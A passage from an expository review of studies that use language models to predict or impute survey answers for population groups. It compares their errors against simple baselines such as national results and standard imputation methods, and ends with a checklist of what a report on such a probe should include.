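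*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 countries. The model starts from a country's overall result for a question and predicts how far a group, such as young women, departs from it. On the kinds of opinion surveys it had trained on, it got the direction of 84% of group differences right, compared with 77% for a statistical model that adds each group's usual departure.

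On 278 questions that Imam had kept out of the training data, an average of 4.5% of the language model's predicted answers would have had to change to match a group's real results. The statistical model's error was 5.1%, so the language model's was 12% lower. Using the national result unchanged gave an error of 5.6%, so the language model improved on its starting point by about 1 percentage point. On a separate set of new questions, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had errors of 3.7% and 3.3% when given the same national results, compared with 4.7% for Imam's model.

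Imam founded the company that develops this model as part of a commercial product. He has not released the model or its training data, or named the sources, so outsiders can't reproduce the results exactly.

The national result would have been just as valuable in the Korean study. Jang and colleagues found an average gap of 29 points between GPT-6-sol's personas and the real groups they represented. Based on their published percentages, using the national figure for every group would have been off by only about 4 points.

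A model can also use real answers to fill gaps in a survey. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) took samples of 500 respondents, deleted half of the answers to one question, and had models fill them in. They then used the completed data to estimate how answers to that question related to political ideology. A sound method's 95% confidence intervals should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

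The table shows how often this happened for 140 Pew questions. The language model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Method | Answers missing at random | Missingness depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the person's profile | 76% | 78% |
| Language model with 100 similar respondents' answers | 91% | 88% |
| Standard statistical method | 96% | 88% |

Real answers from similar people clearly helped the language model, bringing its typical error down to about that of the statistical method. The success is qualified, because the language models used 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. Earlier studies were more positive. According to Holtdirk and colleagues, Kim and Lee found that tuned language models predicted missing answers better than the same statistical method. But Kim and Lee's study judged individual predictions, which can be accurate and still understate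 how much people vary.

In all of these successes, researchers gave the model answers from the population it had to describe. Suh and colleagues used Americans' answers to other questions, Imam used the national result for the same question, and Holtdirk and colleagues used answers from other people in the same survey. The model then infers some people's answers from those of others in their society, so the inference doesn't depend on who wrote the text on the web. Statisticians already have methods for such inferences, and a language model has to beat them to be worth using. Imam's model beat them by a small margin, Holtdirk and colleagues' model didn't, and Suh and colleagues didn't make the comparison.

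The human data also have to come from the right time. Suh and colleagues leave open whether their method can follow changing opinions. Imam's model had an error of 4.6% on 2,145 newer group results, while reusing each group's last known gap from the national figure gave an error of 4.1%. Both methods used current national figures, so the test doesn't show how accurate either would be without a recent survey.

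### What a report on a probe should state

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė make nine recommendations for evaluating synthetic respondents, and several of them apply to any cultural probe. Together with the other findings, they suggest that a report should include:

- The exact model version, the date and the settings, since results for one release may not hold for the next.
- The full prompt and its language, and whether it asks for the model's own answer or describes a population.
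- How the researcher turned the model's output into answers, with a statement that this was fixed in advance. For Jev 1.13, drawing answers at random from its probabilities instead of rounding the average raised the match with people's answer distributions from 0.77 to 0.91. It also cut the match with their correlations from 0.66 to 0.35.
- The results for each order and wording, as well as the number of refusals and neutral answers. An average alone would have hidden the gap between 78 and 58 in the Polish example.
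- What the margin of error covers. If it covers only repeated answers from one model, readers should not take it for the margin of an opinion poll.
- Who the human respondents were, how the survey selected them, when they answered and what exactly it asked them.
- How simple alternatives perform, such as equal shares for every option, the national result, an average of neighbouring countries or a second sample of people.
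- Separate results for averages, spread and the correlations between answers, because a single score can hide a failure on one of them.
- The furthest claim in the chain that the evidence supports. For most probes that ask a commercial chatbot for its own answer, this is that the model tends to choose X.
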